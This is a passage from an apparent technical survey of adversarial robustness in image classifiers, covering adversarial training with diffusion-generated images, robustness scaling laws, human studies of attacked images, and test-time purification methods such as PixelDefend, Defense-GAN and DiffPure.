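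A Gaussian gives every possible image some probability, and random sampling almost never produces an adversarial example, so the blurry samples roughly satisfy the two weaker requirements. But they are far from the true distribution, and a real network has to devote part of its limited capacity to blurry images it will never see in practice.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. With an F₀ that was only 74.47% accurate, a large network still reached 59.83% robust accuracy, above the previous record of 57.14%. Capacity also matters in practice. On ImageNet, five million generated images made almost no difference to ResNet-50 (42.57% to 42.75% at 4/255) but raised the larger ResNet-152 from 44.44% to 45.30%.

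### Why DDPM images worked best

Gowal and colleagues compared four generative models: the variational autoencoder VDVAE, the GANs BigGAN and StyleGAN2, and the early diffusion model DDPM. They trained the same robust classifier on one million images from each. The classifier was a WRN-28-10, a wide residual network with 28 layers and 36 million weights.

The table gives each generator's Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a pretrained network's features for generated and real images. A lower FID is better. The third column shows how often a generated image's nearest neighbour was another generated image, in a pool with equal numbers of training, test and generated images. An ideal generator would score about a third.

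| Source of extra images | FID | Nearest neighbour also generated | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 54.44% |
| Gaussian per class | 117.62 | 99.65% | 55.37% |
| VDVAE | 26.44 | 75.89% | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 70.22% | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 44.65% | 58.17% |
| DDPM | 3.15 | 41.54% | 60.73% |

Images from VDVAE and BigGAN helped little more than the blurs did. They were either too far from real images or too similar to each other. Another experiment suggests that BigGAN's images lacked variety. When Gowal and colleagues trained a classifier on BigGAN images alone, it learned to be robust on a narrow set of easily classified images, and its robust accuracy was 51.61 points lower on real test images than on new BigGAN images. For DDPM, the difference was 5.74 points.

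StyleGAN2's result is harder to explain, since it had a better FID than DDPM but gave a less robust classifier. Gowal and colleagues suspect that it memorised some of the training set. Slightly more of its images were closest to a training image (28.13%) than to a test image (27.22%), whereas the two shares were nearly equal for DDPM. This evidence is weak, and they warn that the distance measure is inaccurate. The comparison with DDPM still shows that FID alone cannot predict how useful a generator will be for adversarial training.

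Training on one million DDPM images alone also gave a more robust classifier than training on the 50,000 real images alone. Generated images do not have the same advantage in ordinary training. In *Improved Diffusion-based Generative Model with Better Adversarial Robustness* (2025), an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier trained only on images from a newer diffusion model reached 91.0% accuracy, while one trained on real photographs reached 92.5%. This fits the theory of Schmidt and colleagues, in which extra examples help a robust classifier much more than an ordinary one.

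### Better diffusion models

Wang et al. kept almost the same training recipe but replaced DDPM with EDM, a newer diffusion model with an FID of 1.97, compared with DDPM's 3.17. They used a version that takes a class as input, so each image came with a label and they no longer needed F₀ for labelling. For sets of one million images, they generated five million and kept the fifth that an ordinary classifier was most confident about.

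The next table shows how the CIFAR-10 record at 8/255 has changed for WRN-70-16, a large network with 267 million weights. None of these classifiers or their generators used images from outside CIFAR-10. CutMix, in the third row, augments the training data by pasting part of one image into another.

| Generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 1 million, DDPM | 86.94% | 63.58% |
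| 1 million, DDPM, with CutMix | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 100 million, DDPM | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 1 million, EDM | 91.98% | 65.54% |
| 5 million, EDM | 92.58% | 67.92% |
| 50 million, EDM | 93.25% | 70.69% |

With 100 million DDPM images, Gowal and colleagues passed the 65.87% that the best earlier classifier had reached using extra real photographs. The final EDM run used half as many images for the same number of epochs and scored 4.6 points higher than theirs. On the smaller WRN-28-10, training with one million EDM images gave 63.35%, about the same as the 63.38% from 100 million DDPM images.

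#### Amount

Wang et al. varied the number of generated images while holding the network and the training time fixed. Without generated images, robust accuracy under AutoAttack peaked at 54.37% and fell to 45.29% by the end of training. With 100,000 images, it peaked at 58.85% and then fell by about five points. With 500,000, it reached 62.76% and did not decline afterwards. Larger sets added little, with accuracy reaching 64.05% for five million images and 64.53% for 50 million.

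By that point, the network and the length of training had become the limits on robust accuracy. With 20 million images, extending training from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised robust accuracy from 63.84% to 67.30%. Without generated images, extending it from 400 to 800 epochs brought no benefit.

#### Quality

Wang et al. varied image quality by changing the number of steps a diffusion model took to remove noise, since fewer steps produce worse images. With five steps, the FID was 35.54 and robust accuracy was 57.78%. With ten steps they were 2.48 and 62.81%, and with 20 steps 1.82 and 63.35%. More steps did not help further. Most of the improvement therefore came from eliminating obviously bad images, though training with even those images gave better results than training without generated images.

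Labels seem to matter too. The unconditional version of EDM, which takes no class as input, had an FID of 1.96 at 20 steps, but training on its images gave only 62.45% robust accuracy. Class-conditional images from ten steps gave higher robust accuracy despite a worse FID. A likely reason is that the unconditional images had to be labelled by an ordinary classifier, which mislabelled some of them.

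#### Mixing ratio

With one million generated images, the best share of real images was 30%. With five million, 20% was better by at most 0.2 points. Wang et al. also retested augmentations such as CutMix and found that none improved robust accuracy when the classifier was trained with a million EDM images.

#### Other datasets

The gains were larger on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. Wang et al. raised the record for robust accuracy at 8/255 from 34.64% to 42.67% and increased clean accuracy from 63.56% to 75.22%. Extra data helped more on CIFAR-100 because it has a tenth as many real images per class. On SVHN, robust accuracy was 56.83% without generated images and 61.09% with DDPM images, and Wang et al. raised it to 64.01%.

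TinyImageNet has 100,000 training images in 200 classes taken from ImageNet, each 64 by 64 pixels. Robust accuracy was 21.56% without generated images and 23.40% with a million images from an EDM trained only on TinyImageNet. It was 31.30% when the EDM was trained on all of ImageNet. Most of the improvement therefore came from what the generator had learned from real photographs outside TinyImageNet's training set. The 26.66% that Gowal and colleagues had reported for TinyImageNet also relied on a diffusion model trained on ImageNet.

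#### Costs

Wang et al. defined an epoch as 50,000 images regardless of the size of the generated set, so adding images did not make an epoch slower. The best results still needed a lot of computing. At the speeds they report, generating 50 million images would take about four and a half days on four A100 graphics processors, and training the large network for 2,000 epochs would take about two weeks on eight.

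In return, the classifier loses less clean accuracy than is usual in adversarial training. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 robust classifiers from RobustBench with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, Wang et al.'s classifier has 93.25% clean accuracy, only about two points below the 95.34% Bunzel uses for a similar ordinary network, though six points below the best ordinary classifier of any design. On CIFAR-100, their WRN-28-10 has 72.58%, compared with 80.75% for an ordinary one.

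Scaling up this approach later brought CIFAR-10 robust accuracy to 73.71%, and the highest entry in Bunzel's copy of the leaderboard stands at 75.28%.

### Aligning the classifier with the diffusion model

Once a developer has trained a diffusion model to generate images, its internal activations are also available. Huang and colleagues use them as a second training signal. For each training image x, they add a little noise and pass the result, x(t), through the frozen diffusion model to obtain a description h_D(x(t)) from its middle layers. PGD meanwhile produces the attacked image x̂, and the classifier computes its own description, h_C(x̂). A small three-layer network P translates the classifier's description into the format of the diffusion model's. The alignment loss is

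L_align = −cos( P(h_C(x̂)), h_D(x(t)) ),

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The total loss is

L = L_AT + λ · L_align,

with L_AT as the usual adversarial training loss and λ = 1.2. The attacker has altered the classifier's input but not the diffusion model's. To keep the loss low, the classifier must describe an attacked image in much the same way as the diffusion model describes the original.

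On CIFAR-10 with 50 million generated images, alignment raised the robust accuracy of ViT-B/2, a vision transformer, from 71.31% to 72.03% and its clean accuracy from 94.35% to 95.13%. The gain is larger when data is scarcer: without generated images, the robust accuracy of a WRN-34-10 rose from 55.27% to 57.71%.

For ImageNet, Huang and colleagues generated four million images and tested two networks at 4/255:

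| Network | Adversarial training | With alignment | With generated images | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 49.40% | 51.77% | 54.34% | 56.42% |
| ViT-B/16 | 51.62% | 52.95% | 54.88% | 55.53% |

Generated images helped both networks more than alignment did, and the two gains were largely additive for ConvNeXt-B. Both networks started from DINOv3 weights, which were pretrained on a large collection of other images, so these results do not show what training on ImageNet alone could achieve. Alignment also helped a ViT-B/16 trained from scratch, which rose from 48.06% to 50.24%.

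Two further experiments suggest that diffusion models are particularly well suited to this alignment. Huang and colleagues trained a network with the same design as the diffusion model's encoder to classify noisy images, then aligned the robust classifier with that network instead of the diffusion model. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 62.62%, compared with 63.35% without alignment and 64.09% with the diffusion model. When they used features from DINOv3 or two other widely used pretrained networks as the target, training collapsed within a few epochs. Alignment with the diffusion model adds only about 4% to training time on CIFAR and 13% on ImageNet.

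More recent work has combined generated images with changes to the training loss. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) reports 36.20% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100 with a WRN-28-10 and only 50,000 generated images, compared with 30.98% for an earlier training method under the same conditions. Wang et al. had reached 35.65% with the same kind of network and one million images. A better loss may therefore reduce the number of images needed, although 36.20% is well below the 42.67% that Wang et al. reached with a larger network and 50 million images.

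### Why generated images help

Generated images can help on CIFAR-10 even when the generator has learned from the same 50,000 photographs as the classifier. The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues still applies, because it holds for any procedure that turns n examples into a classifier, including fitting a generator and then training on its samples. Generated images cannot make up for information missing from the training set, so their success suggests that plain adversarial training had failed to use much of the information that was there.

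Wang et al. attribute the improvement mainly to image quality, and their experiments with sampling steps partly support this. But quality cannot explain all of it, because the blurry Gaussian samples helped despite an FID of almost 118, and StyleGAN2 was less useful than DDPM despite having a better FID.

Coverage of the real data explains more of the results. DDPM images were spread across the real data more evenly than other generators' images, while BigGAN images lacked variety and classifiers trained with them had poor robustness on real photographs. Wang et al. also found that as the generated set grew, accuracy on attacked training images fell while accuracy on attacked test images rose. The classifier could no longer memorise the training images and had to learn features that carried over to new ones.

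Huang and colleagues doubt that image quality is the most important factor, and point to an earlier finding that images from diffusion models are easier to classify than real ones. To support this view, they counted how many independent directions of its internal representation a classifier needs to keep 99% of its clean accuracy. A CIFAR-10 classifier needed 14 after plain adversarial training and 11 after training with generated images, so generated images seem to encourage a simpler representation. Alignment raised the number from 14 to 42, and this opposite effect may be why the two methods work well together.

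Easy images are not enough on their own, because BigGAN's were easy and helped very little. The results best fit the view that the images must cover the real distribution, look reasonably realistic and have mostly correct labels. Within those limits, being easier than photographs may help. Huang and colleagues leave that question open, but it matters in practice because a developer who believed easier images help might choose clear, typical pictures over a more varied set.

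### Testing the finished classifier

The trained classifier runs without the generator and always gives the same output for the same image. A white-box attacker can therefore compute its exact gradients. AutoAttack is designed for defences of this kind, so the robust accuracies it measures here are more reliable than those for defences that act at test time.

Gowal and colleagues checked whether their classifiers only seemed robust because their gradients misled the attacks. For the classifier trained on 100 million DDPM images, the first attack in AutoAttack left 68.46% accuracy and the second reduced it to 66.13%. FAB then lowered it to 66.11%, and Square Attack found no further errors. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so it should have found more errors if the gradients had been misleading.

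These figures apply only to the kind of attack used in training. Huang and colleagues report that Wang et al.'s best classifier trained for ℓ∞ attacks keeps 69.78% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 0.5. The version that Wang et al. trained for ℓ2 attacks keeps 84.86% at almost the same budget.

A method that still uses the diffusion model at test time shows why a deterministic classifier matters. In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025) used no adversarial training. They added noise to each image, passed it through a frozen diffusion model and trained only a small classifier on the resulting features. One version kept 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. In the same paper, Auto-PGD alone reduced that version's accuracy to 33.4%, a sign that the 46% figure was unreliable, since AutoAttack includes Auto-PGD and should be at least as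 strong. Huang and colleagues then attacked the same version with a method that accounts for the random noise, and its accuracy fell to 17.3%. For this reason, RobustBench excludes defences that rely on randomness at test time, including many that clean images with a diffusion model.

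## How far more generated data can raise robustness

Wang et al.'s largest network was still gaining robust accuracy when they raised the number of generated images to 50 million. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimated how much further this approach could raise robust accuracy. They fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a network's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Developers of large language models already used such laws to plan training runs.

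### A formula for the loss

The team completed 238 training runs. For the scaling law, they trained wide residual networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on between 5 million and 100 million generated images. Five of their seven generators were versions of EDM that took between 5 and 20 denoising steps. The other two were PFGM++, a close relative of diffusion models, and DG, which uses a discriminator to correct a diffusion model as it samples. The seven generators' FIDs ranged from 35.54 for the five-step EDM to 1.65 for DG. Each run used images from one generator and showed nearly every image to the network only once, so a larger dataset always meant new images.

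The formula is

L = A / N^α + B′ / D^β + E′, with B′ = B · (1 + FID)^ζ and E′ = E · (1 + FID)^ε.

Here L is the TRADES loss on test images after 40 steps of PGD, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The first term is the loss due to the network's limited size, and the second is the loss due to limited data. E′ is the loss that would remain if both the network and the dataset were infinitely large. The best fit was A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24, β = 0.23, ε = 0.16 and ζ = −0.28. Worse images raise E′, because ε is positive, and reduce the loss that additional images can remove, because ζ is negative.

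Because the exponents α and β are small, halving the first term takes about 18 times as many weights, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images. For a network with 366 million weights, 500 million training images and an FID of 1.65, the three terms are roughly 0.06, 0.08 and 0.56. The third term, which neither a larger network nor more images can reduce, therefore makes up about four-fifths of the loss.

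Bartoldson and colleagues tested the formula on images from two generators they had left out of the fit, and it predicted the losses well. It did poorly on the worst images, those from the five-step EDM, so they also fitted a more complicated formula covering all seven generators.

### Better use of computing power

The scaling law can also be used to decide how to divide a fixed amount of computing between a larger network and more images, which matters because adversarial training needs so much computing. The network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate when the images are good, but with the worst images, most of any extra computing should go into a larger network.

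By this measure, Wang et al. had used a network that was too large for the number of images they had. With the same compute, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third the size, with 79 million weights, and reached 71.59% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

Their best classifier, a WRN-94-16 with 366 million weights, reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. It trained on 500 million images, with one real photograph for every seven generated ones, and the generated images came from a pool of 300 million. Another classifier, trained on 300 million generated images and no real ones, reached 71.7% robust accuracy and 93.27% clean accuracy, ahead of Wang et al.'s best on both. The generators that made its images had learned from the real photographs.

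### The predicted plateau

To turn losses into accuracies, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line to their results:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L.

With an infinitely large network, unlimited data and a perfect generator (FID 0), the loss would be 0.48 and accuracy about 90%. With unlimited images from DG, the best generator in the study, accuracy would level off at about 84%. These figures are for the 40-step PGD attack, which leaves accuracy about one percentage point higher than AutoAttack does.

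The study estimates that reaching human performance, which it puts at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations even with unlimited perfect data. Running them on 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors available in 2024 would take an estimated 3,000 years. This training run would be nearly a billion times larger than the one for the study's best classifier, which took a little over 10²¹ operations.

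The measurements cover FIDs down to 1.65 and robust accuracies up to about 74%. Everything beyond that is extrapolation, and the height of the plateau depends on several choices:

- The straight line cannot hold everywhere, since it gives an accuracy of 126% at zero loss.
- The more complicated formula has a floor of 0.52 for perfect images, which corresponds to about 87% accuracy.
- A third fit, a simple power law for the lowest loss at each amount of computing, has no floor at all. For PFGM++ images and 10²⁵ operations it predicts a loss of 0.50, which is below the 0.56 that the main formula treats as unreachable with those images.
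- FID is an imperfect measure of how useful images are for adversarial training, as the comparison of StyleGAN2 and DDPM showed.

The three fits support similar choices of network size, but their estimates of the ceiling differ. The finding that progress is slow is much better supported than the figure of 90%. Both apply only to this training method. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that further progress will need better algorithms and network designs.

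### When the attack really changes the picture

A robustness test assumes that a change of up to 8/255 leaves the correct label unchanged. This assumption is less likely to hold for a robust classifier than for an ordinary one. Faint noise no longer fools the robust classifier, so the attack tends to alter edges, textures and colours that people also rely on.

Bartoldson and colleagues collected the 2,629 test images that their best classifier got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, an OpenAI model that accepts images, assigned each image to a CIFAR-10 class and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people had no time limit and also labelled the unattacked versions.

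People labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly on average, compared with 44% for GPT-4. Assuming people would label all of the other 7,371 test images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. This is close to the predicted plateau, which the team takes as evidence that some attacked images are impossible to classify correctly.

An image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. 727 images, or about 7% of the test set, were invalid. In 39% of these, most raters chose the same wrong class as the classifier. The rest showed no clear object. Leaving out the invalid images raises the classifier's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimated human accuracy to 96.46%.

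Three raters are very few, and these three belonged to the team whose hypothesis they were testing. Someone who expects to find unrecognisable images may give up on a difficult one too soon. But the raters knew CIFAR-10 well, which should have helped them.

The attack also did not cause all of their mistakes. Their accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the unattacked versions, which means that they also mislabelled more than a tenth of the unattacked versions. Some photographs are hard to recognise at 32 by 32 pixels. It is also generous to assume that people would label the other 7,371 images perfectly, so 90.46% is an upper bound on human accuracy for these images.

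The paper's examples leave little doubt that invalid images exist, but their share of the test set is a rough estimate. The human figure depends on which classifier the attack targeted, so its close match with the plateau may be partly a coincidence. Invalid images can also appear during training. In one example, ten steps of PGD changed an image of a horse into one that people could see as either a horse or a dog, while the label remained "horse".

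### More real photographs without adversarial training

Many classifiers have been trained on far more real images than CIFAR-10 or ImageNet contains. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this makes them harder to fool. It compared 36 existing models, mostly without adversarial training, whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The attacks used no gradients and made visible changes to ImageNet images, such as shifting the colours or overlaying a geometric pattern. The study measured the attack success rate, which is the share of images a model classified correctly before the change but incorrectly after it.

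A tenfold increase in training data went with a success rate 3.2 percentage points lower, and a tenfold increase in model size with one 13.4 points lower. But larger models usually train on larger datasets. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, they got

success rate = 137.67 − 0.46 · log₁₀(training images) − 12.53 · log₁₀(weights).

In this fit, ten times as much data lowers the attack success rate by less than half a percentage point. The choice of data may matter more than the amount. The most robust model, the largest version of DINOv2, was trained on a carefully selected collection, and attacks on it succeeded 10.3% of the time. Two models with about 155 times as much training data were almost as robust.

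This differs from the CIFAR-10 scaling law, in which data and network size matter about equally. A likely reason is that in adversarial training, the classifier also learns from new attacks on each new image. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different attacks and kinds of data. Zimmerli and colleagues do show that collecting more photographs is not a substitute for adversarial training.

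### Current records and their cost in clean accuracy

Besides running AutoAttack, RobustBench accepts results from adaptive attacks, in case a defence has been fitted too closely to the standard test. The next table gives the most robust entry in each category, based on data Bunzel collected in 2026. The last column gives the average loss of clean accuracy, in percentage points, for robust classifiers with an ordinary counterpart of exactly the same design.

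| Dataset and budget | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Best ordinary classifier | Average clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.50% | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.50% | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% | 8.5 |

All four leaders use MeanSparse, which is applied after training and suppresses small variations in a classifier's internal features. The CIFAR-10 leader for ℓ∞ attacks has the same WRN-94-16 design as the 73.71% classifier, so the latest gain of about 1.6 points came from MeanSparse, not from more generated images. The newest entry on the leaderboard is from 2024.

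The most robust classifiers are between 4 and 21 points less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary ones. Part of this gap comes from differences in design rather than from adversarial training. The averages in the last column remove these differences, but they include many older and weaker defences. On CIFAR-10, the ten classifiers most robust to ℓ∞ attacks average 93.65% clean accuracy, compared with 87.49% for all 98 entries, so they also lose less clean accuracy than most. The loss is still large on CIFAR-100, where the ten most robust classifiers average only 74.87%.

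### Attacks outside the training budget

Most of these classifiers were trained only against ℓ∞ attacks. Huang and colleagues also tested such classifiers against ℓ2 attacks, with a budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 2.0 on ImageNet. The figures below are accuracies under AutoAttack, without their alignment method.

| Dataset | Network | Generated images | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
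| CIFAR-10 | WRN-34-10 | None | 55.27% | 62.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 63.35% | 66.70% |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 67.31% | 70.25% |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 70.69% | 69.78% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 71.31% | 72.00% |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-B | None | 49.40% | 40.01% |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-B | 4 million | 54.34% | 43.54% |
| ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | None | 51.62% | 53.26% |
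| ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | 4 million | 54.88% | 50.75% |

On CIFAR-10, much of the benefit of generated images carries over to ℓ2 attacks of size 0.5, but the best of these classifiers is about 15 points behind the leaderboard's best for attacks of that size. An ℓ2 change of 0.5 spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values would shift each by 2.3/255, well within the range the classifiers were trained to resist. The WRN-70-16 keeps 89.71% accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack of 2/255. To lower this to 69.78%, the ℓ2 attack has to concentrate its change on fewer values, some of which can then move by more than 8/255.

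Generated images help less reliably on ImageNet. They improved ConvNeXt-B's accuracy under both the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks but lowered ViT-B/16's by about 2.5 points under the ℓ2 attack. Aligning the classifier with a diffusion model's features did more for ℓ2 robustness. Added to training with generated images, it raised accuracy under the ℓ2 attack by 4.10 points for ConvNeXt-B and 5.06 for ViT-B/16, compared with 2.08 and 0.65 points under the ℓ∞ attack.

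Visible changes, such as those in images from steered diffusion models, are harder still to prepare for, and training on them helps only partly. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 on pictures overlaid with geometric patterns. The classifier could then handle patterns with new shapes, sizes and rotations, but not new colours. Six volunteers kept over 93% accuracy even with the strongest patterns.

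Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, ran a larger human study, with 60 recruited participants. They searched BigGAN's inputs for images on which two of four robust ImageNet classifiers, all trained for ℓ∞ attacks of 4/255, disagreed. For example, one classifier might favour "lion" and the other "golden retriever". Ten people then chose between the two classes for each of 1,008 images.

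The four classifiers agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The average had to be 50%, because exactly one classifier in each pair could match a person's choice. No classifier matched people much better than the others, although one could have. An individual's choice matched the majority choice of the other participants about 86% of the time, so the images were not simply ambiguous.

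The more informative results come from 17 other robust classifiers, which Reznik and colleagues had not used to make the images. These agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Classifiers with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people significantly more often. Invalid images may explain part of the remaining error on CIFAR-10, but these results suggest that even the most robust classifiers have different boundaries between classes than people do.

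## Cleaning images at test time

Unlike adversarial training, purification changes the image rather than the classifier. Stutz and colleagues found that ordinary attacks move an image away from the set of natural images, so a model of natural images might move it back. The defender could then protect a classifier already in use without guessing which attack to train against.

### Raising the likelihood pixel by pixel

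Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, first tested whether attacked images really are unlikely ones. They used PixelCNN, a generative model that produces an image one colour value at a time and gives each possible value a probability based on the values before it. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole image:

p(x) = Π p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

A PixelCNN trained only on clean CIFAR-10 images assigned systematically lower probabilities to images attacked within 8/255 than to clean ones. Random noise of the same size also lowered the probability, but it reduced an ordinary classifier's accuracy only from 92% to 87%, so a classifier can still label a low-probability image correctly.

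PixelDefend looks for the most probable image within a distance ε_defend of the input. An exact search is infeasible, and a standard gradient-based optimiser often ended at images that were less probable than the attacked one. Song and colleagues therefore used a greedy search, which goes through the image row by row and replaces each colour value with the most probable one within ε_defend of the original, given the values it has already cleaned. For CIFAR-10 they set ε_defend to 16/255. If the limit is too large, every image becomes more like the same typical picture.

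The strongest of five attacks at 8/255 reduced an ordinary classifier's accuracy to zero. PixelDefend raised accuracy under that attack to 46%, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 92% to 85%. Combining PixelDefend with a classifier trained on single-step attacks raised accuracy under attack to 69%.

These attacks targeted only the classifier, not the purifier. Song and colleagues also tried to attack both together, but the gradients vanished as they passed back through PixelCNN, and the 100 images generated in ten hours of computing all failed. They took this as a sign that such attacks are hard to find. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) soon reduced the defence's accuracy from 46% to 9%.

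### Latent codes and energies

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, replaced the input with the nearest image that a GAN's generator G can produce. For an input x, the defence looks for

z* = arg min over z of ‖G(z) − x‖²

and gives the classifier G(z*) instead of x. The search takes 200 gradient steps from each of ten random starting codes, because a single start can easily get stuck. A perturbation should survive only if the generator can draw it. This is not a complete safeguard, since too many steps made the result reproduce some of the perturbation.

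On MNIST, a white-box fast gradient sign attack with a budget of 0.3 reduced one classifier's accuracy to 21.7%, and Defense-GAN raised it to 98.8%. On Fashion-MNIST, Defense-GAN raised accuracy from 10.2% to 87.9%. But when Samangouei and colleagues made the attacks on substitute classifiers, the same defended Fashion-MNIST classifier was only 58.6% or 47.9% accurate, depending on the substitute. Since an attacker with less information should not do more damage, the white-box attack was probably failing to get useful gradients through Defense-GAN's 200-step search, and its result is weak evidence of worst-case accuracy.

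*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) compared several purifiers on larger photographs of faces, using a classifier that detects eyeglasses and a perturbation budget of 16/255. NVAE, a variational autoencoder, kept 99.43% clean accuracy but had 0% robust accuracy, presumably because it copied the perturbation along with the face. Robust accuracy was 10.80% with a latent search in StyleGAN2, 75.00% when a separate encoder network chose the code, and 90.63% with a diffusion model.

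This comparison used BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation), an attack that runs the purifier normally but computes gradients as if the purifier had returned the image unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found BPDA effective against blurring and JPEG compression, which change an image little, but much less effective against diffusion models, which change even clean images substantially. The comparison may therefore overstate how robust diffusion models are relative to other purifiers.

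Energy-based cleaning runs Langevin dynamics from the attacked image, moving it towards lower energy in small noisy steps. Nie and colleagues list one such defence on CIFAR-10 at 54.90% robust accuracy under BPDA at 8/255 and 84.12% clean accuracy. A related method, which gets its step directions from a denoising network, reached 70.01% robust and 86.14% clean accuracy.

### DiffPure

The diffusion method of Nie and colleagues is known as DiffPure. It uses an existing diffusion model and an existing classifier, and trains neither. Time runs from 0, the unaltered picture, to 1, nearly pure noise. The defence has four steps:

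1. Choose a noise time t*. Nie and colleagues used 0.1 for ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, 0.075 for ℓ2 attacks, and 0.15 on ImageNet.
2. Add noise to the input x_a, which may or may not be attacked: x(t*) = √α(t*) · x_a + √(1 − α(t*)) · noise.
3. Run the reverse process from t* back to 0 in steps of 0.001, so 100 steps for t* = 0.1. Each step also adds a little fresh noise.
4. Give the result to the classifier.

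Nie and colleagues proved that adding more noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With enough noise, the reverse process would start from nearly the same distribution in both cases. But the noise also hides the image's content, so the reverse process might then return a natural image of the wrong class.

A second result bounds the distance between the cleaned image x̂ and the original x. If δ is the attacker's change and the diffusion model's outputs are bounded, then with high probability

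‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + √(e^(2γ) − 1) · C₁ + γ · C₂,

where γ grows with t* and C₁ and C₂ are constants for a given confidence level. The last two terms are the damage that cleaning itself may do, and they grow with t*. The first term never shrinks. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, point out that the bound therefore cannot show that DiffPure removes the perturbation.

The experiments show the same trade-off. Clean accuracy fell steadily as t* increased, while robust accuracy first rose and then fell. Nie and colleagues tested robustness with AutoAttack on 512 images, averaging each gradient over 20 runs of the randomised purifier. To save memory, they computed these gradients with an approximation called the adjoint method.

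| Dataset and attack | Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WRN-28-10 | 89.02% | 70.64% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WRN-70-16 | 90.07% | 71.29% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | WRN-28-10 | 91.03% | 78.58% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | WRN-70-16 | 92.68% | 80.60% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | ResNet-50 | 67.79% | 40.93% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | WRN-50-2 | 71.16% | 44.39% |
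| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | DeiT-S | 73.63% | 43.18% |

At the time, these ℓ∞ results beat the best adversarially trained classifiers with the same architectures. The advantage was larger against attacks those classifiers had not trained on. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 trained against ℓ∞ attacks kept 19.2% accuracy under an ℓ2 attack of size 1 and 4.8% under spatial warping, while DiffPure kept 70.9% and 55.0%.

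Much of the measured robustness depended on the fresh noise in the reverse process. When Nie and colleagues used a deterministic version, robust accuracy on the WRN-28-10 dropped from 70.64% to 39.86%. They concluded that randomness strengthens the defence, but it could also have weakened AutoAttack. Most of the apparent benefit disappeared when Li and colleagues later ran a stronger attack on a WRN-70-16, measuring 45.83% with the random reverse process and 41.21% with a deterministic one.

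### What the noise hides

The usual noise schedule is α(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ β(s) ds), with β rising linearly from 0.1 to 20. At t* = 0.1 the integral is 0.1095, so α is 0.896, close to the 0.9 in the earlier example. The noise in each colour value (standard deviation 0.322) is again more than five times as large as the attacker's change (0.059 after shrinking).

The change as a whole is much easier to see. If the attacker shifts all 3,072 values by the full amount, the change has a length of 0.059 × √3,072, or about 3.3, after shrinking. The noise is longer, at about 17.8, but it is spread over 3,072 independent directions, with a standard deviation of only 0.322 along each. The attacker's change is therefore about ten times as long as the noise's standard deviation in the same direction. The same calculation gives a ratio of more than 20 for a 224-by-224 ImageNet picture with a budget of 4/255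 and t* = 0.15.

Someone with both the original and the attacked image could therefore tell, almost without error, which one a noisy picture came from, so the noise has not erased the attack. Reducing the change to one standard deviation on CIFAR-10 would take a t* of about 0.5. The picture would then have 28% of its original contrast, under noise with a standard deviation of 0.96, and much of its content would be lost too.

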